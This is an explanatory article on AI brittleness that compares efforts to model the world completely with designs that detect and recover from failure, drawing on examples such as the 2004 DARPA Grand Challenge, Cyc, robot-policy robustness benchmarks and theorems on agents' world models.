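# Brittle AI systems: modelling the world completely versus recovering from failure

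## What brittleness is and the two ways to design against it

Brittleness is the tendency of an artificial intelligence (AI) system to work well under the conditions its designers assumed and to fail sharply just outside them. As Lohn (2020) pointed out in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, calling a system brittle means claiming both that it performs well within some bounds and that it breaks readily beyond them. Designers can guard against brittleness in two broad ways. They can try to establish beforehand what conditions the system will face and prepare it for them, or they can build it to detect and correct its own failures while it runs.

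### A fence and a satellite

*Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement*, a 2005 paper by Anderson and Perlis of the University of Maryland, calls brittleness arguably the most important single problem in AI and illustrates it with two machines. One was a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a race that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency held in the Mojave Desert in March 2004. According to the paper, the vehicle kept trying to drive through a fence it could not see.

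They do not name the vehicle, but it was probably Team Caltech's truck. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), the truck veered off course at mile 1.3, went through a fence, tried to return to the road and could not get through the fence again. Caltech's *Autonomous Racing* adds that it ended up tangled in barbed wire. If this is the right vehicle, the failure was a little less blind than the short version suggests, because the software had detected that the truck was off its route and drove it back into the fence while trying to correct the error.

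The race is a good example because the organisers had tested the vehicles first, on a course of about 1.4 miles with obstacles meant to resemble those in the desert. Eight teams completed that course, nine more got part of the way, and DARPA admitted fifteen to the race. Two withdrew before the start, and none of the other thirteen got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile route. Some of those failures were ordinary breakdowns (one vehicle's brakes locked in the start area), but several vehicles that had handled the test course met something in the desert that nobody had prepared them for.

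The other machine was a satellite. Its operators commanded it to turn and look at an object away from Earth, but did not include a command to turn back. Once it had turned, it could not receive further commands, and they lost it. Anderson and Perlis do not name the satellite or give a date, so the case is better as an illustration than as evidence. It is still useful because no part of the satellite broke and it carried out its instructions exactly.

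### What a system was built for

Whether a failure counts as brittleness depends on the system's design specification, which is the set of tasks and conditions, written down or implied, for which the designers built it. *Self-adjusting autonomous systems* (Cox and Perlis, 2011) remarks that nobody would expect Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to play even mediocre checkers. Deep Blue's restriction to chess is narrowness, which its makers intended. A system is brittle when it fails under slight departures from the conditions it ought to handle.

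The specification of a hand-written program is a list of assumptions. In Lohn's example of automatic braking without AI, an engineer decides how the car will respond to the radar and the speed reading, and writes those decisions into code that colleagues can review and test. But some assumptions are never written down. The satellite's operators in effect assumed that they would always be able to send the next command, which is easy to assume without noticing.

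The designer of a trained system makes few such decisions. He or she chooses the examples and the training procedure, and training determines the responses, so the examples imply most of the specification. If all the footage used to train a driving system comes from dry, sunny places, then the system is designed for dry, sunny roads, whether or not anyone has said so, and a snowy road is an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the training data. Developers usually measure performance on data they held back from training, but Lohn notes that they almost always draw it at random from the same collection, so the test has the same gaps as the training data and does little to expose them.

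Anderson and Perlis imagine a Mars rover that classifies more than 90 per cent of rock samples correctly at a desert test site on Earth, but labels nearly everything "unknown" when it reaches Mars. The mission is failing even though the rover is operating as designed.

### Perturbations, expectations and unknowns

Anderson and Perlis define a perturbation as any change in the world or in the system itself that affects performance, such as a rock on the track or a sensor knocked out of alignment. Perturbation tolerance is the ability to return quickly to the expected level of performance afterwards, so a system can fail temporarily and still be perturbation-tolerant.

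An expectation is a stored prediction that a system can check against what it observes. For example, a satellite might store the expectation that a signal from Earth will arrive at least once a day. An anomaly is an observation that departs from an expectation, such as two days of silence. The fence was a perturbation regardless of what the vehicle's software contained, but without a stored expectation of forward progress, the software could not detect the lack of progress as an anomaly.

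Chess is a closed domain because its rules determine every position that can arise. The Mojave Desert is an open domain, since nobody can list in advance everything a vehicle might encounter there. DARPA reported that one vehicle got stuck on a football-sized rock, another got tangled in loose wire, and a third repeatedly backed away from roadside bushes.

The same race illustrates the problem facing a resource-limited agent, which has too little time, memory, computation or data to consider everything relevant. According to DARPA, research vehicles of the day often moved very slowly because they relied on heavy computation. The race allowed ten hours for 142 miles, which required an average of just over 14 miles an hour, so a vehicle that stopped to examine every bush would have run out of time.

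The last distinction, from Thomas Dietterich's *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), is between known unknowns, the uncertain aspects of the world that a system can reason about explicitly, and unknown unknowns, which its models do not capture at all. A diagnostic program that gives a patient a 30 per cent chance of having pneumonia is handling a known unknown. If the patient has a disease that the program's list omits, that disease is an unknown unknown, and the program will spread its probabilities over the diseases on the list, however carefully it calculates them.

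### From expert systems to trained ones

Complaints about brittleness go back at least to the expert systems of the 1980s, which encoded a specialist's knowledge as if–then rules. These programs gave expert answers in cases the rules covered, but might give nonsense in cases slightly outside them. Cox and Perlis cite *Building Large Knowledge-Based Systems* (1989), by Douglas Lenat and R. V. Guha, for the problem. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, similarly said in an interview quoted by Dietterich that almost any error will paralyse a typical program, while a person whose first attempt fails finds some other way to proceed.

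Writing in 2017, Dietterich described three periods in the history of AI. In his account, researchers from 1958 to 1984 worked mostly on fully known worlds such as board games, where any uncertainty came from unfinished computation. From about 1980 they began to represent uncertainty by assigning probabilities to variables they had identified beforehand. He thought a third period had begun, in which systems would have to act robustly despite things nobody had modelled.

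Learning from data spared designers the work of writing rules, but they still had to anticipate the situations in which a system would need to learn. Schmill, Oates and colleagues argued in *The Role of Metacognition in Robust AI Systems* (2008) that learning makes a system more robust only in situations where its designers prepared it to learn.

Lohn doubted that "brittle" was the right word for deep neural networks. He thought it overstated how well they perform within their bounds. The best image classifiers of 2020 still failed more than once in a hundred uses, whereas aviation standards range from about one failure in a thousand hours for low-risk functions to one in a billion for the most critical. He also thought the word overstated how abruptly they fail outside those bounds, because in his experiments performance declined gradually as the inputs grew stranger, sometimes at a rate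 comparable to that of humans. These results may not hold for later systems, but they show that how sharply a system fails should be measured in each case rather than assumed.

### Prevention and recovery

Modelling aims to prevent failure. The designers learn as much as they can about the circumstances the system will face and build that knowledge into its world model, which is whatever it uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Schmill and colleagues describe a plain version, which they call defensive design, in which the engineer tries to list the ways the system might fail and provides for each. When this works, the vehicle steers round the fence and carries on, with no failure to repair. Other people can also inspect the provisions before anyone's safety depends on them. Foresight is the only protection when the system could not recover from even one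 failure.

Designers who rely on recovery accept that some failures will happen and try to keep them short and minor. The system checks its observations against its expectations, and when it detects an anomaly, it acts to restore performance or limit the harm. It may recalibrate a sensor, try another route, or switch to a fallback, a simpler behaviour such as stopping or asking for help. Anderson and Perlis propose doing this with a monitoring module they call the metacognitive loop.

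Recovery is attractive because a system can benefit from it without understanding what has gone wrong. Anderson and Perlis argue that a system that merely detects a problem can ask for help, proceed by trial and error, or give up and work on something else. Schmill and colleagues add that the world can disturb a system in a great many ways, but these disturbances produce a limited number of kinds of failure, and there are even fewer useful responses. They treated the idea that one general catalogue of failures and responses could serve many different systems as a hypothesis still to be tested.

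Recovery can start only after something has gone wrong, and it works only if the system can still act and has time to do so. Spacecraft engineers have long worked with this limit. NASA's *Fault Protection* (1995), a statement of practice from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives the main purpose of automatic fault protection as putting the craft into a safe state in which it can still receive commands. It makes an exception for critical events, such as firing the engine to enter orbit, when the craft cannot safely stop and wait for instructions.

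Much of the case against modelling comes from people who were building recovery systems. Cox and Perlis say that the attempt to cover all possible failure states has proven intractable. Anderson and Perlis make a milder claim. They grant that designers can often anticipate a system's problems and build in specific remedies, but doubt that this will be the most effective strategy in the long run. The milder position is easier to defend, because engineers in the safety-critical industries that Lohn surveyed use both approaches. They look for faults before a system enters service, and they detect and respond to failures in real time. The balance between the two varies with how serious a failure would be.

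### What each strategy would have required

To prevent the failure at the fence, the designers would have needed sensors that detect thin wire, software that treats wire as an obstacle, and a way to plan a path around it. None of this is unusual once someone has anticipated fences, but anticipating fences would not have helped the vehicle that got stuck on a rock.

To recover, the vehicle would have needed to check that its position was advancing along the route. It would have had to measure that position without relying on the obstacle sensors, and preferably without relying on the wheels, since wheels can spin against a fence. The response could have been as simple as backing up and trying elsewhere. The same check would have caught a different failure in the Golem Group's vehicle, which stood on a steep hill in gear, with its engine running and too little throttle to climb. The check would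 not have freed a truck already caught in barbed wire, and backing up does not always work either. Team TerraMax's vehicle, the one that met the bushes, reversed and corrected itself several times before it stopped for good at mile 1.2.

In the satellite's case, modelling would have meant making one prediction, that the turn would break the radio link. A check for this, on board or on the ground, could have rejected any command to turn away that lacked a command to return. For recovery, Anderson and Perlis suggest a general expectation of frequent communication from Earth. The satellite would also have needed a stored instruction to turn back after too long a silence. It could not get help from Earth once the link was broken, so everything it needed to recover had to be on board beforehand.

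Voyager 2 had such a remedy. On July 21, 2023, planned commands inadvertently pointed the probe's antenna two degrees away from Earth, and it could no longer receive commands or send data back (NASA, 2023). But its software resets its orientation several times a year, and the next reset was due on October 15, according to Gizmodo, so the silence would have lasted 86 days at most. NASA's station in Canberra ended it sooner by sending an unusually strong signal, which reached the probe and turned the antenna back, and full contact resumed on August 4. The scheduled reset is even simpler than the device Anderson and Perlis had in mind. It runs whether or not there is a fault, and it limits how long this kind of mistake can last.

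The two strategies overlap, because an expectation is already a small model. "The vehicle should be moving forward" is a prediction about the world, and Schmill and colleagues allow either the designer to write such predictions or the system to learn them. A description of the vehicle running normally can be short because it doesn't have to list everything that might stop the vehicle, which would be endless. But the description can also leave out too much. At mile 6.0 officials paused the Digital Auto Drive team's vehicle so that a wrecker could pass. Standing still was correct during the pause, so a bare expectation of forward progress would have raised a false alarm. When the vehicle started again, the football-sized rock held it in place, and the same alarm would have been right. To tell the two situations apart, the monitoring software would have needed to model the pause as well.

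## Building a model that covers more circumstances

Designers who rely on foresight have to account for the relevant circumstances before a system runs. They can write facts and rules by hand, confine the system to conditions they have studied, or train it on data in which the conditions vary. They can also choose plans that still work when some of the numbers in the system's model are wrong.

### Writing the knowledge down

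Cyc is the most ambitious attempt to encode common sense by hand. Douglas Lenat began it in July 1984 at MCC, an American research consortium, and his company Cycorp took it over in 1995. Lenat thought expert systems were brittle because they had no general knowledge to use when a problem fell outside their specialty. A doctor whose medical knowledge doesn't cover a case can still reason from everyday facts, such as that a patient cannot be in two places at once.

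Cyc's staff write statements in a formal language, for example that every animal with a backbone has a mother. A reasoning program combines the statements. From this one and the facts that Rex is a dog and that dogs have backbones, it can conclude that Rex has a mother. The staff divide the statements into contexts, and statements may contradict each other only if they are in different contexts.

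The collection grew from about one million statements in 1994 to about 24.5 million in 2017. By 2002 the project had cost $60 million and taken 600 person-years of work. Customers have used it for particular jobs, such as answering clinical researchers' questions at the Cleveland Clinic, but it never became the general foundation for AI that Lenat had hoped for.

In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) defend the approach by arguing that anyone can inspect its reasoning, because each conclusion comes with the steps that led to it and the origin of every fact used. They also claim that Cyc can reason quickly in a very expressive logic, while most such systems use a simpler and faster one. They suggest that trustworthy AI will have to combine explicit knowledge with large language models rather than rely on Cyc alone.

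The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a catastrophic failure because it needed endless additions and could not develop by itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), which is sympathetic to common-sense reasoning, describes Cyc's reception outside the company as lukewarm and suggests that its proprietary design may be one reason. That secrecy also makes the makers' claims hard to check. Cyc's size is another problem. *Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) lists Cyc among the ways to expand a model and notes that every component designers add may introduce an error.

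Facts also help only if the system can sense what they refer to, which the vehicle at the fence could not.

### Restricting the conditions

Engineers of automated vehicles often restrict a vehicle to the conditions its model covers instead of expanding the model. The engineering society SAE International calls the conditions in which a driving system's makers intend it to work its operational design domain. These can include the type of road, the area, the weather, the time of day and the traffic. For example, one vehicle's domain might be the mapped streets of a single city, in any weather except snow.

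Hazard analysis helps engineers decide where to set the domain's boundaries. Under ISO 26262, an international standard on malfunctions in vehicle electronics, analysts take a function such as braking and list the ways it could go wrong, such as braking hard for no reason. They pair each malfunction with driving situations and rate how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises, and how easily those involved could avoid the harm. The ratings determine how rigorous the engineering has to be. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any malfunction, such as when low sun blinds a working camera. If engineers cannot make the system safe enough in a given condition, they can exclude that condition from the domain.

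The exclusion only helps if the vehicle enforces it. Fog can arrive in the middle of a journey, so the vehicle has to detect that it is leaving its domain and then hand over to a driver or stop somewhere safe. A domain also describes only conditions, not everything that can happen within them. A mattress can fall onto a dry motorway in daylight, and the hazard analysis will cover it only if somebody thought of it. For this reason, one aim of ISO 21448 is to reduce the number of hazardous situations that nobody has identified.

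An easily measured condition may still be the wrong one to measure. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) reports 80 manipulation attempts by a cheap robot arm using four learned policies, which are programs that turn camera images into movements. The experimenters cut the room's light by a factor of 11.5, but the cameras compensated and the images barely darkened. A limit on room brightness would therefore have been a poor check on the images the policies received.

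### Training on varied data

Many robot policies are now vision-language-action models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. Their designers collect demonstrations rather than list the circumstances a robot might face, and hope the demonstrations are varied enough to prepare the policy for what it meets in use.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested how well this works. They started from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, on which the better policies succeed more than nine times in ten. They then changed one thing at a time, such as the position of the outside camera, the arm's starting pose, the lighting or the layout of the objects. These are the success rates of four of the ten policies, in per cent:

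| Policy | Unchanged | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

Fei and colleagues call some of these changes modest. That is fair for a camera turned by 2 to 10 degrees, but less so for one moved to twice its original distance. The sharp falls still clearly show brittleness, because a person doing the same tasks would hardly notice most of the changes.

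Several policies coped well with poor lighting, and follow-up experiments showed that this was because of the camera on the robot's wrist. With every camera blacked out, success fell almost to zero, but with only the outside camera blacked out, three policies still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of attempts. Several policies also ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target object moved, which suggests that they had learned where the target usually was. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success dropped nearly to zero, and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

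Fei and colleagues then retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs recorded under varied conditions. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent, but the training viewpoints differed from the test viewpoints by only 5 degrees, so the new data filled gaps in the range of viewpoints more than it widened that range. The team did not vary the arm's starting pose in training, and success in tests that changed the pose rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent. The retraining helped mainly with the kinds of change that the team had included in the data.

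The changes also interact, and OpenVLA-OFT did worse under two at once than the team had predicted from its results under each alone. Training a policy separately for moved cameras and for noisy images therefore may not prepare it for both together, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of conditions.

Newer policies do better on the same test. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports an overall score of 85.7 per cent for π0.5, the successor to π0, and 75.4 per cent under camera changes. π0 scored 53.6 per cent overall, or 69.4 in a rerun. But these tests change the scene before the robot starts to move. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) changed it mid-task, for example by moving the target while the arm was reaching for it. They ran 8,000 pairs of attempts for each of fourteen policies, one attempt with the change and one without, with identical actions up to that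 point. The change lowered every policy's score, by 11.0 to 25.7 percentage points, and π0.5 fell from 79.7 to 65.7 per cent. Moved objects and altered camera images caused the largest drops.

Physical robots show some of the same pattern, on much smaller samples. In *Dynamics-Aware Meta-Imitation for Generalization to Unseen Robotic Manipulation* (2026), dimming the light from about 300 to 27 lux reduced successes from 49 to 46 in 50 attempts, while rotating the camera by about 13 degrees left only 11 successes in 50. Simulated tests in *RoboLab* (2026) also found policies robust to lighting, with 90 to 100 per cent success. However, those policies tolerated movement of the outside camera and depended on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position. So "robust to camera changes" means little unless the tester specifies which camera moved and which cameras the policy relies on. A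 factory could avoid much of the problem by bolting the cameras in place, a small-scale example of an operational design domain.

### Training and planning in a learned simulator

Staging every variation with real objects is slow, so robotics teams also train learned simulators, which are networks that predict what the cameras will show after a given movement. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey, lists three uses for these simulators: producing artificial training runs, replacing the real world when testing a policy, and planning. Some policies, known as world-action models, learn to predict future images and movements together.

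In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026), a vision-language-action policy proposes eight courses of action, a learned world model predicts where each will lead, and the system carries out the most promising one. Planning this way raised success from 65 to 77 per cent on sixteen familiar tasks, and from 25 to 49 per cent on new variants of familiar kinds of object. The gain came from what the model had learned about the world, since an untrained predictor in the same role did worse than the policy alone.

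On tasks with new objects or new motions, success stayed near zero with or without the world model. The model chose the best of eight proposals, so it could not help when all eight were bad. Learning to predict the future also does not guarantee a robust policy. In Zhang and colleagues' test, world-action models were not consistently better or worse than vision-language-action models, though the policies also differed in size and training.

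Simulators that learn from demonstrations can also go wrong on commands that the expert demonstrators never gave. This matters for preventing brittleness, because a robot in difficulty is likely to need movements that no successful demonstration contains. *ΔWAM* cites work that tries to fix this weakness with a broader range of actions.

### Hedging against errors in the model

Some of a model's numbers will be wrong, no matter how designers obtain the model. Designers can use robust optimisation to choose a plan that will still be acceptable if those numbers are wrong by a limited amount.

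Dietterich explains it with a simple planning problem. A planner chooses two quantities, x₁ and x₂, to make a score J(x₁, x₂) as high as possible, subject to two limits:

ax₁ + bx₂ ≤ r and cx₁ + dx₂ ≤ s.

If the score is also a linear function, the best plan lies on the edge of what the limits allow, typically at a corner where limits meet. Dietterich warns that a model is most likely to be wrong there. If the true value of *a* is slightly higher than the designer believed, the supposedly best plan breaks the limit.

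To hedge, the designer adds an error to each number, so that a becomes a + δₐ, and imagines an adversary who picks the errors to do the most damage. The planner then chooses the plan with the best worst case. An adversary who could push every number to its extreme would force the planner into a very poor plan, so the designer limits the sum of the errors to a perturbation budget B. By solving the problem for several values of B, the designer can see how much the score falls as protection increases.

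Suppose a robot has ten deliveries to make and each could run up to six minutes late. A schedule that allows for every delay at once needs an hour in reserve. A schedule with twelve minutes in reserve can absorb any delays that total twelve minutes or less, such as two full delays or several shorter ones, and the robot can use the other 48 minutes.

Developers often add a penalty for complexity during training to stop a model from memorising its examples. Dietterich reports a proof that, for linear support vector machines, a standard type of classifier, adding this penalty is equivalent to training against an adversary who can shift the examples. The size of the penalty corresponds to the total amount the adversary can shift them.

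Conditional value at risk applies the same caution to decisions whose outcomes depend on chance. Most planning methods maximise the average total reward of a run. A conservation plan could have a good average and still let a species die out a quarter of the time. Conditional value at risk at 10 per cent is the average of the worst tenth of outcomes, and a planner can maximise that instead.

In Dietterich's illustration, the worst tenth of outcomes have an average return of 3.06 under the original policy and 3.94 under the policy that maximises conditional value at risk. However, the second policy produces significantly fewer high returns. Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on the stakes. It may be sensible for the endangered species but wasteful for a program that recommends films.

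The caution also protects against errors in the model. Dietterich cites a proof by Chow and colleagues that maximising conditional value at risk is equivalent to planning against an adversary who can alter the model's probabilities. At each step, the model gives a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s will lead to state s′. The adversary can multiply these probabilities by any factors that leave a valid distribution, as long as the product of the factors along any course of events stays within a budget η. Planning for the worst tenth of outcomes corresponds to η = 10, so the policy allows for a bad course of events being up to ten times as likely as in the model.

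But if the model gives an event a probability of zero, multiplying it by ten still gives zero. And if the model has no state for "caught on a fence", the adversary has no number to alter. Robust optimisation has the same limit, since it considers only errors in a, b, c and the other quantities already in the equations. Both methods guard against known unknowns that the designer has misjudged, but not directly against circumstances the model leaves out. A cautious plan may survive such a circumstance by luck, for instance because the hour in reserve also covers a flat tyre.

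### Modelling causes

Some models stay accurate in more circumstances than others. A driving system might learn from recordings that cars take longer to stop when their windscreen wipers are on. The correlation is real, because rain makes drivers use their wipers and also makes the road slippery. But the system's prediction will be wrong when a driver uses the wipers to clear dust on a dry road.

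A causal model represents which variables affect which others, so it can predict the result of an intervention, a deliberate change to one of them. In this case, the grip of the road affects the stopping distance and the wipers do not. If the car moves to an icy region, its designers need a new figure for grip but can keep the rest of the relationship. Dietterich says scientists look for causes because knowing which variables are causally connected lets them make successful predictions in new situations, as long as the causal variables are the same. He adds that causal models tend to be more compact than models built on correlations and can be easier to learn. Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim have worked out formal conditions for when a causal conclusion carries over from one setting to another.

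The policies that reached for an object's usual position had the opposite problem. During training, that position predicted where to reach only because the target was usually there.

A causal model is hard to learn from recordings alone, because they often fit several causal explanations, and a demonstration contains only the action the demonstrator took and what followed. *ΔWAM* tries to fill this gap with a learned simulator, which predicts what would follow from each of eight small changes to every demonstrated movement. The method identifies which parts of the predicted future respond to these changes and gives them extra weight in training, so that the policy focuses more on what its actions can affect and less on the background.

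According to the paper, this raised the overall score on LIBERO-Plus from 79.0 to 87.8 per cent, the best in its comparison. That total is doubtful, because the paper's scores for each kind of change, weighted by the number of LIBERO-Plus tasks of that kind, average about 83 per cent. This would put the method behind π0.5 unless the team tested a different mix of tasks. The scores also vary widely, from 96.2 per cent for changes in the robot's starting pose to 60.9 for camera changes and 58.4 for layout changes. The interventions take place inside a learned simulator, so where it predicts the effects of an action incorrectly, the policy will learn to attend to the wrong things.

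### Proving safety against a model

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a much stronger use of a world model in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They would require three components: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that, according to the model, the system meets the specification. Such a proof can cover every situation the model describes, while testing can only sample the situations a system might meet.

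For the lost satellite, the model would contain the equations for the craft's orientation and its antenna, and the specification would require that the craft can always receive a command within a day. A verifier would find that the turn away from Earth breaks this requirement and would reject the command. But if the engineers had left out the fact that the antenna turns with the craft, the verifier would approve the same fatal command with a valid proof.

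The main objection to the proposal is that the guarantee is only as good as the model, and an open domain contains things that no one has put in the model. Dalrymple and his co-authors reply, in essence, that a model can be conservative without being complete. Where the engineers are unsure what will happen, the model can allow a range of outcomes, and the proof then has to hold for all of them. That is a reasonable answer for uncertainties the engineers can describe. But like the perturbation budget, it doesn't protect against things they have left out. Allowing for a range of antenna positions doesn't help if they forgot to include the antenna. And if the range of outcomes is wide enough to include almost anything, the verifier may be unable to approve any useful action.

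Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set up a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop the idea, with Dalrymple as its director. For robots in open settings, the models available in 2026 are still far from what such a proof would need. *ΔWAM* notes that its method measures how the simulator's predictions respond to an action, while the real environment's response remains unknown. A proof would need a reliable limit on the difference between the two responses, which a benchmark success rate does not provide. The approach looks more practical for something like a satellite's orientation, where engineers already have the equations of motion and can measure how far the craft departs from them.

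## How much of the world a capable agent must model, and why no model is complete

Hand-written rules, varied training data and learned simulators all leave some circumstances out of a system's model. These gaps would matter less if an agent could perform well while knowing little about how its environment works. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that limit how well such an agent can perform.

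### Coping with changed conditions

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, studied an agent that must make good decisions under many different conditions. Its regret in each condition is the gap between its average score and the best average score possible. They proved that an agent with low regret across a large enough set of conditions must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. When regret is small, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to it, and an agent with no regret must have the true model.

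For example, the driving system that judged stopping distances by the windscreen wipers would have to respond to the road's grip instead to keep predicting well when drivers wipe off dust, the road freezes and the wipers break. An outsider who saw its predictions under enough of these changes could work out which variables affect which.

In the proof, the outsider mixes two conditions, for example a dry road with probability q and an icy one otherwise, and varies q until the agent switches decisions. The switching point depends on the true probabilities. With enough switching points, the outsider can calculate the causal links and their strengths, although the outsider may miss weak links if the agent's decisions are imperfect.

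Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find decisions with low regret. A causal model is therefore both necessary and sufficient for this kind of robustness.

The theorem requires low regret under every mixture of simple interventions on the relevant variables, which is far more than any real test covers. It also excludes a few finely tuned environments, such as one where a variable changes the spread of outcomes but never their average. And it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, as when a program reads a medical scan. Yamin, Deka and colleagues report in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions that do affect the environment. They also point out that the agent in these results receives a label for the condition it is in.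 A robot in the desert would have to discover for itself that something had changed.

### Pursuing long goals

The second theorem concerns an agent that pursues many goals in one unchanging environment. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent always sees which state it is in, and that each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. They also assume that the agent can reach any state from any other.

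A goal in this setting is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between several sequences. For example, a maintenance robot's goal might be to either repair a machine through a series of operations or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence. The agent's failure rate, δ, measures how far it may fall short of the best possible agent. If δ is 0.1, the agent achieves every goal up to depth n at least 90 per cent as often as the best agent would.

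Let P be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can see what the agent would do for each goal can calculate an estimate P̂ that satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The estimate comes from giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot arm drops a cup in 30 per cent of its attempts to lift it, and we want to infer this rate from its choices. The robot can meet its goal either by moving left and then dropping the cup at most k times in the next 50 attempts, or by moving right and then dropping it more than k times. It can't control the drops, so the best it can do is choose the likelier alternative. With k at 20 it should go left, and with k at 10 it should go right. Its choice should switch near k = 15, which gives an estimated drop rate of about 15 out of 50, or 30 per cent.

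For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator in the formula is 50 × 0.9, or 45. If P is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.105, so the estimate lies roughly between 0.39 and 0.61. If P is 0.001, the error is at most about 0.0067, which is smaller in absolute terms but more than six times the probability itself, so even an estimate of zero would satisfy the bound. The depth would have to exceed 2,200 for the maximum error to be as small as the probability.

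The cup example shows why a capable agent's model can leave out rare events. If the arm drops the cup once in a thousand attempts, then 50 attempts will pass without a drop about 95 per cent of the time, so the robot should go left even when k is zero. The same is true for any drop rate below about 1.4 per cent, including zero, so a robot that treats drops as impossible would make the same choices.

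The bound proves that competent agents can be ignorant of rare events, though not that they are. Richens and colleagues conclude that a suboptimal agent, or one with a limited horizon, need only learn the more common transitions. This matters for brittleness because the theorem measures competence by how often the agent succeeds. A vehicle with no model of fences could still qualify as competent if fences were rare enough on its routes, and a crash that wrecked it would count the same as any other failure.

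An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to learn a model, but an agent whose goals take several steps does. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody could recover even rough transition probabilities from the choices of the first kind of agent, even if it always chose optimally.

They also tested the recovery procedure on agents that broke the theorem's assumptions. In a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions, the trained agents failed completely on some goals at every depth, so the bound gave no guarantee for them. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This result is encouraging, although the environment was tiny.

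### What the assumptions exclude

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the theorem, with a weaker guarantee, to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, as long as δ is below one half. For the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error is about 0.19 when P is 0.5 and about 0.07, or 70 times P, when P is 0.001.

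The extension applies even to an agent that can see nothing, an odd consequence that Cifuentes acknowledges. This is because the goals refer to the true state of the environment, and an agent may achieve a goal without knowing that it has. If the goals referred to the agent's observations instead, an optimal agent would no longer need to know the underlying environment. For example, a vehicle whose goal was to get the reading "no obstacle ahead" would not have to learn whether there was a fence.

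Two of the remaining assumptions exclude much of what makes brittleness a problem. The first, that probabilities are fixed, rules out drifting sensors and freezing roads. The second, that the agent can get from any state to any other, rules out permanent failures like the lost satellite, since some sequence of actions would always bring it back.

The 2024 theorem is closer to the problem of brittleness because it deals with changed conditions. Richens and colleagues compare the two results and conclude that adapting to a new environment requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. For example, an agent can plan well in a familiar place if it knows that running wipers and slippery roads go together. It needs to know how they are causally connected only when something changes one without the other.

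### Why no model is complete

Dietterich gives two reasons why building a bigger model will never produce a complete one. The first is the qualification problem, which is that it is impossible to list every precondition of an action. A car needs fuel, a charged battery and working parts to start, but it also won't start with a potato in the tailpipe, and nobody would think of every condition of that sort. The second is the ramification problem, which is that it is impossible to list every consequence of an action. The satellite's operators knew that their command would point the craft at a new target, but overlooked that it would also cut the radio link.

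These arguments rely on examples and are not proofs. They don't apply to closed domains such as chess, but they are persuasive for open domains, because people who try to complete such a list keep finding something to add.

Dietterich also argues that a complete model would be undesirable even if it were possible, because of a rough rule from the theory of machine learning:

error rate ∝ model complexity / training data size.

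By this rule, a model ten times as complex needs ten times as much data to reach the same error rate. Rare events require even more data, since a developer who wants ten examples of a one-in-a-thousand event must collect about ten thousand cases. The rule summarises proved results but is not a theorem about any particular system, and very large neural networks often make fewer errors than it would predict from their number of adjustable parameters. The rule still supports Dietterich's practical conclusion that every AI system will have to act without a complete and correct model.

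Another argument starts from the fact that an agent is part of the world. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) contrast a person playing a video game, who could in principle hold the whole game in mind, with an agent that lives inside the environment it is trying to change and is smaller than that environment. A complete model of the environment would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so the agent's model of itself would have to be as large as the agent.

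A model can also change what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping a road still under construction, while the builders look at the map and build the road differently to prove it wrong. No map could be accurate, however detailed. A navigation service has a milder version of this problem when it announces that a road will be empty and drivers fill it.

This undermines a standard way of reasoning under uncertainty, in which an agent starts with a set of possible worlds and rules out those that conflict with its observations. If the true world isn't in the set, the agent may switch between wrong hypotheses forever and draw wrong conclusions about causes. The diagnostic program whose list omits the patient's disease is a small example.

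Demski and Garrabrant, who call their paper an informal survey, concede that an agent smaller than the world might still know the true laws of physics and the starting conditions, but be able to work out the consequences only very approximately. An agent's small size alone doesn't rule out a correct model if the world follows compact rules.

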